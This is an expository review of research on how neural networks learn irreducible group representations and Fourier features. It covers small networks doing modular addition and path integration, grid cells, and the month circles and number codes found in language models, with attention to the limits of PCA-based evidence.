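*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes how training proceeds when the initial weights are tiny. The loss typically stays flat for long stretches between sudden drops.

At first, every neuron is dormant, meaning that its weights are too small to affect the output noticeably. Neurons in a network with one hidden layer influence each other's training only through the remaining error, so dormant neurons develop independently. Each one changes so as to increase its utility,

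$$U(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\langle f(x;\theta),\, r(x)\rangle\right],$$

where $f(x;\theta)$ is the output of a neuron with weights $\theta$, and $r(x)$ is the target minus the network's current output. Utility is high when the neuron's output points in the direction of the error that remains. While the weights are small, their direction changes much faster than their overall size, so a neuron can align with a useful direction long before it has any visible effect.

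In a network that squares each neuron's input, doubling all of a neuron's weights multiplies its output by eight. The neuron's size therefore grows in proportion to its utility times the square of its current size. If utility is constant and a neuron grows from size 0.001 to size 1, reaching 0.002 takes half of the time and growing from 0.1 to 1 takes less than 1 per cent. As a result, the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops abruptly.

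Once a neuron becomes active, all the active neurons quickly adjust together to minimise the loss. This changes the remaining error, which gives the dormant neurons a new utility to increase, and the cycle repeats. Kunin and colleagues applied this account to modular addition and found that networks learn Fourier modes in decreasing order of their strength in the encoding of the input numbers.

The alternating account approximates gradient descent. Kunin and colleagues proved that it becomes exact as the initial weights shrink to zero, but only for diagonal linear networks, which multiply each input by a product of two weights. The general case is still open.

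### Why a neuron specialises in one irrep

Marchetti and colleagues extended the analysis to all finite groups and to sequences of any length $k$. Their networks receive each group element as a rearranged copy of the encoding vector $x$, a fixed list of numbers with one entry per group element. On a clock, for example, hour 3 is $x$ shifted by three places. The networks are trained to output the copy for the product of the whole sequence. If $x$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, this is the usual one-hot code.

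For two inputs, a neuron that squares its total input computes

$$(p + q)^2 = p^2 + 2pq + q^2,$$

where $p$ depends on the first element and $q$ on the second. One element alone reveals nothing about the product, because the other could turn it into any answer. The terms $p^2$ and $q^2$ therefore contribute nothing to the neuron's utility, and only $2pq$ matters. With $k$ inputs and an activation that raises its input to the power $k$, only the term that multiplies all $k$ contributions matters.

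In the Fourier domain, the utility splits into a separate contribution from each irrep. Let $\alpha_\rho^2$ be the share of a neuron's squared weights that belongs to irrep $\rho$. The largest possible contribution from that irrep is proportional to $\alpha_\rho^{k+1}$, because the contribution multiplies $k$ sets of input weights and one set of output weights. The shares add up to 1, so dividing the weights among equally useful irreps lowers the total utility. With two inputs and two such irreps, a neuron that uses one of them has a utility of 1, while a neuron split equally between them has $2 \times (1/\sqrt{2})^3 \approx 0.71$. With five inputs, the split neuron has only 0.25. The neuron with the highest utility therefore uses a single irrep, plus its complex conjugate if that is a different irrep.

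### The order in which networks learn irreps

The irrep that a network learns next is the one, among those it hasn't yet learned, with the highest score

$$\frac{\lVert \hat{x}[\rho] \rVert_{\mathrm{op}}^{\,k+1}}{(C_\rho n_\rho)^{(k-1)/2}}.$$

Here the matrix $\hat{x}[\rho]$ is the irrep's Fourier coefficient in the encoding vector. Its operator norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, measures the irrep's strength. The irrep has dimension $n_\rho$ over the complex numbers, and the constant $C_\rho$ is 1 for a real irrep and 2 otherwise, so a sine and cosine pair on the clock has $C_\rho n_\rho = 2$.

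In a one-hot code every irrep has strength 1, which leaves only the denominator.

| Irrep, with one-hot inputs | $k = 2$ | $k = 3$ | $k = 4$ | $k = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional, real | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sine and cosine pair | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Four-dimensional, real | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Six-dimensional, real | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

With two inputs, a four-dimensional irrep thus scores half as much as a one-dimensional one, but with five inputs it scores only a sixteenth as much. Marchetti and colleagues use this to explain why Chughtai and colleagues, who trained networks on pairs of inputs, saw no fixed order. Random differences between initial weights can hide a twofold difference in score much more easily than a sixteenfold one.

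A network can learn an irrep that barely reduces the loss before one that reduces it much more. For one-hot codes of the 120 permutations of five objects, the same theory implies that learning the sign irrep removes less than 1 per cent of the initial loss, while learning the four-dimensional standard irrep removes about 13 per cent. The sign irrep still comes first because the score measures how much a single neuron can gain, and one neuron can capture only a small part of a four-dimensional irrep.

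To test the bias towards low-dimensional irreps, the researchers trained networks on the symmetries of a triangle with two to five inputs. The delay between learning the one-dimensional sign irrep and the two-dimensional rotation irrep grew with sequence length, as the formula predicts. Because they also changed the initial weight size at each length, and the learning rate between two and three inputs, the results are better evidence that the delay grows than of how much it grows.

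Marchetti and colleagues describe their result as a form of strong universality, in which networks acquire irreps from lower to higher dimension. Networks trained on one-hot codes follow this order, but other encodings of the same group can reverse it. With two inputs, a network learns a four-dimensional irrep before a one-dimensional one if the four-dimensional irrep is more than 26 per cent stronger in the encoding. With five inputs, the threshold is 59 per cent.

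The theorem also applies only when the scores differ, but with one-hot inputs and an odd modulus, every frequency in modular addition has the same score. The formula therefore doesn't favour frequency 14 over frequency 15, so the choice must come down to chance, and we would expect it to vary between random seeds. The two four-dimensional irreps for permutations of five objects also tie, so the formula can't explain the preference for the standard one. Wu and colleagues traced that preference to the number of neurons each irrep needs. The networks that showed it used ReLU units and learned their own embeddings, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

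The proof also assumes that a whole group of neurons activates together, and that these neurons stay in their irrep while they reduce the loss. In simulations, neurons stayed closer to a single irrep as the initial weights got smaller, which supports the second assumption in the regime the theory describes. The proof also requires a polynomial activation, though ReLU networks had similar learning curves. Networks with tanh units behaved as predicted with three inputs, but with two inputs they learned several irreps at roughly the same time. The Taylor expansion of tanh around zero has no squared term, so tanh can't multiply two inputs in the way the theory requires.

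### Width, recurrence and depth

A neuron's useless terms still appear in the output, and other neurons have to cancel them. With two inputs, two neurons are enough, because

$$pq = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(p+q)^2 - (p-q)^2\right].$$

A product of $k$ inputs takes at least $2^{k-1}$ such powers. For a cyclic group $G$ with $|G|$ elements and neurons that raise their input to the power $k$, the construction by Marchetti and colleagues solves the task exactly with

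$$(k+1)\,2^{k-1}\left\lfloor \tfrac{|G|}{2} \right\rfloor$$

hidden neurons. That is 36 neurons for adding two hours on a clock, 1,344 for six and 33,792 for ten. In 2,205 training runs, the width that networks needed grew roughly as the formula predicts. Somewhat narrower networks often found good partial solutions.

Because composition is associative, a recurrent network can avoid this growth by combining the first two elements, then combining the result with the third, and so on. Marchetti and colleagues construct such a network from the weights of one that composes pairs, so the same 36 neurons can add any number of hours. A deep feedforward network can combine neighbouring pairs in parallel, which takes three layers for eight elements and ten for 1,024. In both constructions, the connections between successive steps or layers split into a separate block for each irrep, like the matrices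 that update position in the mathematical account of path integration.

These proofs show that efficient solutions exist, but not that training finds them. The evidence on training comes from an experiment with recurrent networks on the group $C_n \times C_n$, which represents positions on an $n$-by-$n$ grid whose opposite edges are joined. The networks learned one irreducible representation at a time, and their recurrent weights split approximately into the expected blocks. Marchetti and colleagues call this partial evidence and say much more is needed to show that training reliably finds such solutions.

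Transformers may have other methods of composition. Liu and colleagues (2022) showed that they can track many groups, including all commutative ones, with a fixed number of layers if the layers are wide enough. The same irreps can therefore support sequential, parallel and shortcut methods.

### Following each neuron to the end of training

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* examines each neuron's final state instead of the order of learning. Its networks have one hidden layer, square each neuron's input, and train on every pair of group elements, encoded as one-hot vectors. The main theorem is that, starting from random weights, each neuron converges with probability one to a single irreducible representation and its conjugate.

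The proof treats training as climbing a landscape. Let $\hat\theta_1[\rho]$, $\hat\theta_2[\rho]$ and $\hat\xi[\rho]$ be the matrices that describe how much of irrep $\rho$ is in a neuron's weights for the first input, the second input and the output. Training increases the energy

$$\Omega = \sum_{\rho} n_\rho \operatorname{tr}\left(\hat\xi[\rho]^{*}\, \hat\theta_2[\rho]\, \hat\theta_1[\rho]\right),$$

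where the sum excludes the trivial irrep and the star denotes the conjugate transpose. The energy is high when the output matrix matches the product of the two input matrices. Some resting points of this process spread a neuron's weights over several irreps, but they are saddles, like the top of a mountain pass, and a random start almost never leads to one. The proof eliminates the other unwanted resting points in a similar way.

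At the remaining resting points, each of the three matrices has rank one, meaning it is the product of a column and a row. This result is new for non-commutative groups, and it accounts for part of the circuit that Wu and colleagues found. The inputs to that circuit's neurons have the form $u^{\mathsf T}\rho(x)v$, which corresponds to a rank-one matrix. But rank one allows any $u$ and $v$, so the theorem doesn't explain two restrictions in the circuit, that $u$ must come from a finite set and that all the neurons must share the same $v$. Marchetti and colleagues nonetheless consider the two findings essentially equivalent.

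For commutative groups with no real irreps apart from the trivial one, such as addition with an odd modulus, the theory also describes the whole network. In the limit of infinitely many neurons, every frequency is equally common and the phases are spread evenly around the circle. If both inputs use the same weights, the score for each candidate answer $c$ is, up to scale and a constant,

$$2\,[c = a+b] + [c = 2a] + [c = 2b],$$

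where each bracket is 1 if the equation holds and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the correct answer, 1, scores 2, while 6 and 3 score 1 because they are twice the inputs. These two lower peaks come from the squared terms, which this network doesn't fully cancel, but the correct answer still wins.

Which irrep a neuron ends up with depends on its initial weights. For commutative groups, the researchers proved that the irrep with the largest initial share wins if the phases are already aligned, and they compare this to a lottery. In experiments on the permutations of four objects, more neurons settled on high-dimensional irreps, which random initial weights favour. On average, each three-dimensional irrep starts with 9/24 of a neuron's squared weights and the sign irrep with 1/24. This initial advantage may explain why the experiments seem to show the opposite of the bias towards low dimensions,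 even though the maximum energy for each irrep falls with dimension exactly as Marchetti and colleagues' score does for two one-hot inputs.

The results are probably compatible because the training differs. In the small-weight theory, neurons with high utility grow sooner, so irreps with high scores appear first. The spectral proof fixes the size of each neuron's weights and lets only their direction change, so high energy doesn't make a neuron grow sooner. A network could therefore learn the sign irrep first and still finish with most of its neurons devoted to larger irreps.

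The theorem describes the eventual limit of training on a simplified loss, which is accurate when the network's outputs are small. The researchers proved that real training stays close to this simplified version, but their proof covers only a limited time, so the theorem's conclusion isn't proved for real training. Their experiments suggest that it holds anyway. For a group of 21 elements with three-dimensional irreps, each neuron concentrated on one irrep, the neurons' matrices approached rank one, and the network reached perfect accuracy. The proof that the trained network answers every pair correctly covers only commutative groups. Since the networks train on every pair, the theory doesn't address why networks generalise to pairs they haven't seen.

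Both theories predict that a wide enough network eventually uses all the available irreps. This matches McCracken and colleagues' simplest networks, but neither explains why adding a trainable embedding or another layer makes a network use only a few of them.

### From two-dimensional shifts to grid cells

Kunin, Kymn and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to the brain in *A group theoretic perspective on path integration*. They proved, and confirmed in experiments, that a simple recurrent network learns to compose group elements one irrep at a time, in order of each irrep's contribution to the target. For shifts of the plane, these irreps are the two-dimensional Fourier modes from which hexagonal patterns can be built. Neurons abruptly specialise in single irreps and form independent modules. Within each module, the neurons' phases are spaced almost evenly, like the corners of a regular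 polygon.

This goes beyond Marchetti and colleagues' result for recurrent networks. The two papers share four authors, and *Sequential Group Composition* says that a theory of how recurrent networks learn remains a major open challenge. The new proof is best read as a result about simple networks rather than about the trained navigation models in general.

The modules also differ from those in the brain. The neurons in each module all carry one wave, like a set of band cells, so a further mechanism must select and combine the three waves of a grid-cell module. The theory therefore fits trained path integrators, where band units do much of the integrating, better than it fits the entorhinal cortex.

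The mechanism differs in a similar way. In the recurrent network that Marchetti and colleagues constructed, every hidden unit combines the running total with the latest movement, like a conjunctive cell. But each unit carries only one irrep, so for shifts of the plane it would be a conjunctive band cell.

The group $C_n \times C_n$ alone can't determine the hexagon, because it specifies how steps combine but not the angle between them. The same group describes a square floor and a slanted one. Any preference for particular spacings and directions has to come from the encoding vector. In a navigation task, the shifted copies of this vector act as the place-cell targets, and the strength of each wave in them determines when the network learns that wave. Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to hand-picked targets therefore also applies here. The choice of targets matters all the more because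 the learning-order formula raises differences in strength to the power $k+1$.

Kunin, Kymn and colleagues also want to explain why grid cells emerge abruptly in development. In the small-weight theory, neurons change for a long time without visible effect and then grow quickly, so the change would look abrupt to an experimenter. But Guardamagna and colleagues found tori in rat pups too early for the circuits to have learned from errors in tracking the pups' own walks. If stepwise learning did produce the tori, it must have used another signal, and no theorem covers that case.

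Other assumptions separate these proofs from brains. The two-layer theory of learning order requires nearly zero initial weights, a finite group, noise-free inputs and gradient descent on a known target. Finiteness is probably the least serious of these, because a plane can be treated as a small patch of a large torus. It is much less clear that synapses start out so weak or change by something like gradient descent. Experimenters could get some evidence by recording the same pups daily from before the first torus appears. If stepwise learning builds the grid system, modules should become detectable one after another.

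## Measurements on language models trained on ordinary text

The networks in the last few sections learned to navigate, add or compose, so each had a group built into its task. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in ordinary text. Yet language models also place the months on a circle and encode numbers with waves of fixed periods. Much of this structure follows from the statistics of the text, and a model can have the structure without using it to calculate.

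### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need at least two dimensions, whereas many interpretability researchers had assumed that each feature of a language model is a single direction in its activity. A feature qualified if no change of axes could split it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. A circle qualifies because the cosine of an angle leaves only two possible values for its sine, so the two don't vary independently. The paper calls such features irreducible in a statistical sense unrelated to irreps.

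"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" describes a search of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rebuild a model's activity from a few directions at a time, chosen from a large dictionary. The researchers grouped similar directions and examined the activity that each group rebuilt. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score for irreducibility. Each formed a circle in calendar order. Weekdays and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B.

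The researchers then asked GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday.

| Model | Correct weekdays (of 49) | Correct months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has both circles and does no better than guessing, so a circle of months is not evidence that a model can add months.

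Engels and colleagues tested whether the circle affected the answers of the two models that could do the task. At the word that names the day or month, they found the plane in which the model's activity forms a circle and moved the activity to the point for a different day or month. They set the rest of the activity at that word to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as strongly as replacing all of the layer's activity. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B, the answer depended mostly on the point's angle. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" also lay closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" did, although training text mostly names whole days.

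These interventions show that the models read the starting day or month from the circle, but not that they then add by rotation. A model that read the month's number from the circle and added in some other way would respond identically.

### Adding months in base ten

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied this next step in Llama-3.1-8B. To find the month six months after August, Llama computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating August's point on the circle by 180 degrees.

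The researchers looked for small subspaces of activity that each hold one variable, such as the starting month. Copying the activity in such a subspace from one prompt into another should change the answer as if only that variable had changed. At the last word of the prompt, they could change the starting month and the number of months separately until layer 18, where the model combined them. They could not reliably detect a circle for the answer at that word until layers 22 to 25.

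Copying activity between tasks gave stronger evidence. When researchers copied the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. It gave the predicted month about as often as it answers ordinary month questions correctly. In the other direction, activity from "six months after August" made the model complete an unrelated addition with 14, or sometimes 114. The copied activity also distinguished a sum of 3 from a sum of 15, which a code that had already wrapped round at 12 could not do, because both mean March. Even when the model gave the wrong month, as it did for "twenty months after October", the correct sum appeared in 63 per cent of these tests.

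The sum itself has a Fourier code. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), by Tianyi Zhou and colleagues, reported waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number codes of several language models and argued that the models use them to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to read the sine and cosine of the sum in ordinary additions, and found waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They then used these probes to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. For example, setting the waves to their values for 6 instead of 7 should change the answer to "four months after March" from July to June. The interventions worked on all three tasks, but only after the researchers made the waves ten times stronger than normal, so other activity probably also affects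 the answer.

Most of layer 18's contribution came from 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the layer's neurons. Silencing them reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while silencing all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86 per cent. Each of the 28 works at one period, and neurons that share a period together produce an arrow that points to the sum's place on the circle. For 18 + 4, the arrows for periods 10 and 20 both point to 2. Without the two neurons at period 2, the model gave more probability to answers that were off by one.

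The model therefore calculates with irreps, but not those of the twelve-month cycle. Its longest period, 100, is a multiple of all the others, so the range of the code is also 100. This is closer to the hierarchy Wei and colleagues propose for grid modules than to a residue code, whose range can far exceed its longest period.

These results come from one model, and it is unknown how that model turns 14 into February. They don't contradict the experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, because those models could have read the month from a circle and then added in the same way.

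### How co-occurrence produces a circle

If the model doesn't rotate the circle to add months, something else must explain why the circle is there. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace it to how often words appear near each other. Their theory covers word embeddings such as word2vec, which give each word a list of numbers based only on such co-occurrences. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear close together, and $P_i$ the overall frequency of word $i$. The embeddings approximate the strongest eigenvectors of the table

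$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j},$$

each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

Suppose that the association between two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and February have the same value as November and December. Each row of the table is then the row above it moved along by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are Fourier modes. If $C(d)$ is the association between months $d$ apart, the strength of frequency $k$ is

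$$\lambda_k = \sum_{d=0}^{11} C(d)\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k d}{12}\right),$$

and month $m$ has the coordinates $\sqrt{\lambda_k}\cos(2\pi km/12)$ and $\sqrt{\lambda_k}\sin(2\pi km/12)$.

For example, suppose a month's association with itself is 1, and the association between two months halves with each month of separation, counting the shorter way round the year. Frequencies 1, 2 and 3 then have strengths of 1.98, 0.98 and 0.61. Frequency 1 is the strongest, so a plot of the two main directions shows the months in a circle, and the weaker frequencies bend this circle into further dimensions.

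This code carries a representation of the cyclic group in the strict sense, because moving forward one month rotates each sine and cosine pair by a fixed angle, as a step across the floor does in the mathematical account of path integration. But a word embedding is only a table of numbers and does not apply those rotations itself.

Karkada and colleagues found that associations between months on Wikipedia follow this pattern fairly closely and fall off roughly exponentially. The curves they predicted matched word embeddings and the internal activity of language models. For historical years, which don't wrap round, the theory predicts an open curve, and they found one. For US states, it predicts slowly varying waves across the map.

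They then tested what happens when months never appear together. From a co-occurrence table for 25,000 words of Wikipedia vocabulary, they removed every entry that paired two months, as if no sentence had mentioned both. The resulting 1,000-dimensional embeddings still placed the months in a circle in the correct order. (The researchers left May out of this analysis.)

This is because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the reverse, so the months' positions can be recovered from their associations with such words. Removing the entries for pairs of months changes at most 144 numbers, while the strength of the seasonal pattern grows with the number of seasonal words. A handful of highly seasonal words restored the circle, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" did not. The test used word embeddings, so it is indirect evidence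 about language models, which can also learn from word order and longer contexts.

### Chords and stars

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the argument to any finite group and to continuous groups such as rotations. If a group's transformations leave the co-occurrence table unchanged, the words' coordinates are entries of the group's irrep matrices. The text determines how strong each irrep is. They compared the predicted and actual positions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

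| Items | Group | Source of the code | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Shifts around the year | Co-occurrences in 17 million words of Wikipedia | 0.96 |
| 24 major and minor chords | Transposition and inversion | Co-occurrences in 371 Bach chorales | 0.98 |
| The same chords | Transposition and inversion | Activity of ChordBERT, a small model of chord sequences | 0.91 |
| 188 stars and constellations | Rotations of the sphere | Activity of Mistral Large 2, a language model | 0.92 |
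| 39 stars and constellations | Rotations of the sphere | Co-occurrences in four star guides | 0.55 |

Transposition moves all the notes of a chord up or down by the same amount. Inversion exchanges major and minor chords and reverses the direction of later transpositions, so the group is not commutative. The strongest irrep in Bach has frequency 5, which puts chords a fifth apart next to each other and forms the circle of fifths. The strongest irrep for the months has frequency 1, which puts them in calendar order. Both groups contain twelve shifts, and the difference between the two circles comes from the text.

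The cosine of 0.98 is not a fully independent test, because the theorem guarantees these irreps once the co-occurrence table has the symmetry. It is more informative to measure how closely real text follows the symmetry. Replacing entries that should be equal with their average explained 82.2 per cent of the variation in the chord table, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much. ChordBERT is a better test of how far the account extends, since the theorem doesn't cover transformers.

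In the first work on stars, Berdnikov and Liokumovich found that language models encode celestial objects on a sphere when asked which ones are close together. Storan and colleagues predicted that the code should contain more than a sphere. If the similarity of two objects depends only on the angle between them, the code consists of spherical harmonics, the waves that fit on the surface of a sphere. The three harmonics of degree 1 are the coordinates of a point on the sphere. Degree 2 has five finer patterns, and degree 3 has seven.

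In Mistral Large 2, the first four main directions of activity were mostly of degree 1 and the next four were of degree 2, followed by degree 3. Five of the seven models examined had this order. But the angle between objects explained only about half of the variation in the similarities, so the symmetry is far from exact.

It is also uncertain what text the models learned this from. The Wikipedia sample showed almost no relation between co-occurrence and position in the sky. Four of 24 astronomy books showed such a relation, and the researchers selected them for it. These books show that text with the required symmetry exists, but not that Mistral learned its sphere from such text. In simulations, matching the sky as well as Mistral does would have taken 32 to 64 times as much text as the four books contain, a plausible amount for a large model's training data.

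### Fourier peaks without readable remainders

In *Convergent Evolution*, Deqing Fu and colleagues took the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, in order, from many systems and calculated how strongly they varied at each period. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system they examined, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, recurrent language models, and older word embeddings. The peaks appeared even in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others. The researchers call this agreement spectral convergence.

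They use geometric convergence for a stricter kind of agreement, in which a linear classifier can read a number's remainder from its embedding. They measured this with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T},$$

which is 0 for guessing among $T$ remainders and 1, or 100 per cent, for perfect classification. At period 10 the remainder is the last digit, and a kappa of 85 per cent means that the classifier gets about 87 per cent of the digits right.

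To compare architectures fairly, they trained models with about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. Gated DeltaNet is a recent recurrent network, and the LSTM is the older kind that Banino and colleagues used for navigation.

| Code | Kappa at period 2 (%) | Kappa at period 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | Chance | Chance |
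| Counts of each number | Chance | Chance |

The LSTM's peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's, yet its embeddings did not let a linear classifier recover the last digit.

Fu and colleagues prove that this can happen. The total power at period 10 and its harmonics depends only on the average embedding for each last digit. If all ten averages are the same, that power is zero and a linear classifier can't beat guessing. A peak is therefore necessary for linear classification of the last digit, but it isn't sufficient, because numbers with the same last digit may be scattered so widely around their average that the ten groups overlap.

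Their proof uses a code with a single coordinate. Write each number as $n = r + 10m$, so that 37 has $r = 7$ and $m = 3$, and let

$$e(n) = r + Bm.$$

With $B = 0.001$, 37 has the value 7.003. All numbers ending in 7 have values between 7 and 7.1, and a classifier can identify the last digit of every number. With $B = 1$, the numbers 37, 46 and 55 all have the value 10. The 1,000 numbers now share only 109 values, and numbers with the same value always have different last digits, so no classifier of any kind can get more than 10.9 per cent right. The average values for the ten last digits are still exactly one unit apart, so the power at period 10 hasn't changed.

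In a code with many dimensions, separation depends on the direction in which the groups differ most compared with their internal scatter:

$$\lambda_{\max} = \max_v \frac{v^{\mathsf T} S_B\, v}{v^{\mathsf T} S_W\, v}.$$

Here $S_B$ describes the spread between the group averages and $S_W$ the scatter within the groups. The ratio was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer. The LSTM's spectrum also closely resembled that of the raw counts, which suggests the LSTM learned little about numbers beyond how common they are. Remainders became readable from the LSTM when the researchers added residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output.

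Fu and colleagues warn against inferring modular structure from a Fourier spectrum, and cite Nanda and colleagues' work on modular addition as an example of this inference. The warning is sound for spectra alone, but Nanda and colleagues also ablated the frequencies and measured how much worse the model performed.

### Which parts of the text make remainders readable

To find out what the transformer learned from, the researchers changed the training text in several ways and trained it again.

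| Change to the text | Kappa at period 10 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers in each sequence | 53.0 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
| Text cut into windows of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped with those of another sequence | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | Chance |

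The peaks were nearly identical in every case. Number frequencies are enough to produce them, but readable remainders also depend on which words and other numbers appear nearby. The learning method matters too, since even with one number per sequence, the transformer scored higher than word2vec did on the unaltered text (29.3 per cent). Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, from AdamW to Muon raised the transformer's score from 72.1 to 85.4 per cent but lowered that of Mamba-2, another recurrent network, from 80.1 to 76.7.

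The remainders that classifiers could decode from the models reflect the way people write numbers. Accuracy for remainders on division by 3, 7 and 9 stayed near chance in all the models. Remainders on division by 5 were harder to decode than last digits (63.5 against 85.4 per cent accuracy), although the last digit determines them. This is probably because a classifier for division by 5 has to group 0 with 5, which are on opposite sides of the period-10 circle.

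Models trained only on addition can learn the same code in a different way. When numbers have up to nine digits, the model handles them in blocks of three digits. Each block of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, plus any carry, so the task contains modular addition. Transformers trained on this task developed nearly perfect codes for remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10. When every number and sum fitted into one block, the task required no modular addition. The codes then varied with the optimiser and random seed, and remainders were mostly unreadable. Training on sums in base 15 instead of base 10 produced readable remainders on division by 3, 5 and 15.

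A model may not use a remainder that can be read from it. A transformer trained on the original text later learned long addition faster than one trained on text with randomly replaced numbers, but the replacement also removed everything else the model could have learned about numbers from the text. The tests on Llama's layer 18 are better evidence of use because they involved changing the waves and observing the answer.

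### Waves from principal component analysis

Researchers usually find these circles with principal component analysis (PCA), which identifies the directions along which data vary most. These components are eigenvectors of a covariance matrix, so the argument about months also applies to them. If the covariance between values at two times depends only on the interval between them, the components of a long recording are approximately sines and cosines. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives a similar result for physical systems whose statistics are the same at every lattice point.

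*Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Maxwell Shinn's paper on "phantom oscillations". Data that are smooth, or that consist of shifted copies of one signal, give oscillating components even if nothing in the system oscillates. Very different systems can therefore produce the same components.

*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a simple case. Suppose that every neuron carries the same brief signal $z(t)$, but neuron $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a small time shift $\tau_i$, perhaps because the experimenters recorded it in a different session. Its activity is

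$$y_i(t) = a_i\, z(t + \tau_i) \approx a_i\, z(t) + a_i \tau_i\, z'(t).$$

The population carries only one signal, but PCA finds a second component that looks like the signal's derivative, $z'(t)$. If the signal is a single bump, its derivative rises above zero and then falls below it, like one cycle of a wave. In *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, simulated neurons with random delays traced a horseshoe in the plane of the first two components.

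A smooth sequence with two ends can produce a similar shape. Its first two components are often close to $\cos \pi t$ and $\cos 2\pi t$, where $t$ runs from 0 to 1. Because $\cos 2\pi t = 2\cos^2 \pi t - 1$, plotting one against the other gives an arch.

The circle of months is not an artefact in this sense. An arch closes into a ring only if December is as strongly associated with January as other neighbouring months are with each other, and in real text it is. But a model could learn this ring from the text without ever adding months. Evidence of group computation requires intervening on the step in question. Researchers can test how the model adds by copying the sum from one task to another. Moving a point on the month circle instead tests how the model reads its input.

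### Does the caution apply to neural recordings?

This caveat applies most directly when researchers use PCA to define the cycle itself. *Minute-scale oscillatory sequences in medial entorhinal cortex* measures the phase of a slow, ring-shaped pattern of activity as the angle in the plane of the first two components. Researchers could calculate such an angle for any smooth recording, so the angle alone can't establish that the population goes through a cycle. Neurons firing repeatedly in the same order would be much better evidence, because PCA can't create that order in the raw spikes.

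The evidence from grid cells is less vulnerable because their periodic firing is visible in maps of single cells, without PCA. Gardner and colleagues did use PCA before they looked for the torus, but smooth firing in individual cells can't explain it, because their shuffled data kept each cell's smoothness over time and had no comparable long bars.

The statistical explanation is harder to rule out than the artefact. Karkada and colleagues suggest that a network that learns to predict an animal's next position from its past paths would form Fourier modes for the same reason that word embeddings do. Sorscher and colleagues' theory of trained path integrators uses much the same mathematics, but with similarities between place-cell targets instead of word associations. On this view, the waves in grid cells might reflect regularities in the animal's experience rather than a need to add up movements.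 However, the tori appear in rat pups before the pups explore, which is evidence against this explanation.

Llama represents the answer on a circle without having computed it by rotation. At the last word of the question, the circle for the answer appears several layers after the model has computed the sum. A researcher who recorded only those later layers would find a circular code for the correct month and might wrongly conclude that the model had reached it by rotation. Grid cells could likewise represent a location they did not compute, if band cells add up the movements and pass on the result.

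## Comparisons across models and the transfer of interpretations

The more closely two systems agree, the more researchers can infer about one from studying the other. In small networks that add numbers, researchers can check each inference against the weights. Language models are harder to check, so most tests measure how much of a finding from one model still holds when researchers apply it to another.

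### From one modulo-113 network to another

Suppose an investigator has worked out how the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied adds modulo 113 using frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The investigator then receives a second transformer of the same design, trained from a different random seed.

The second network will very probably place the numbers on a few circles and score each candidate answer $c$ by a weighted sum of cosines of $2\pi k(a+b-c)/113$. Chughtai and colleagues tested four transformers trained on this task. After they found each network's frequencies, using only the components that fit this description gave an average loss of 0.02, compared with 4.7 for guessing. The number of frequencies is also roughly predictable. McCracken and colleagues cite a range of three to eight for transformers of this kind.

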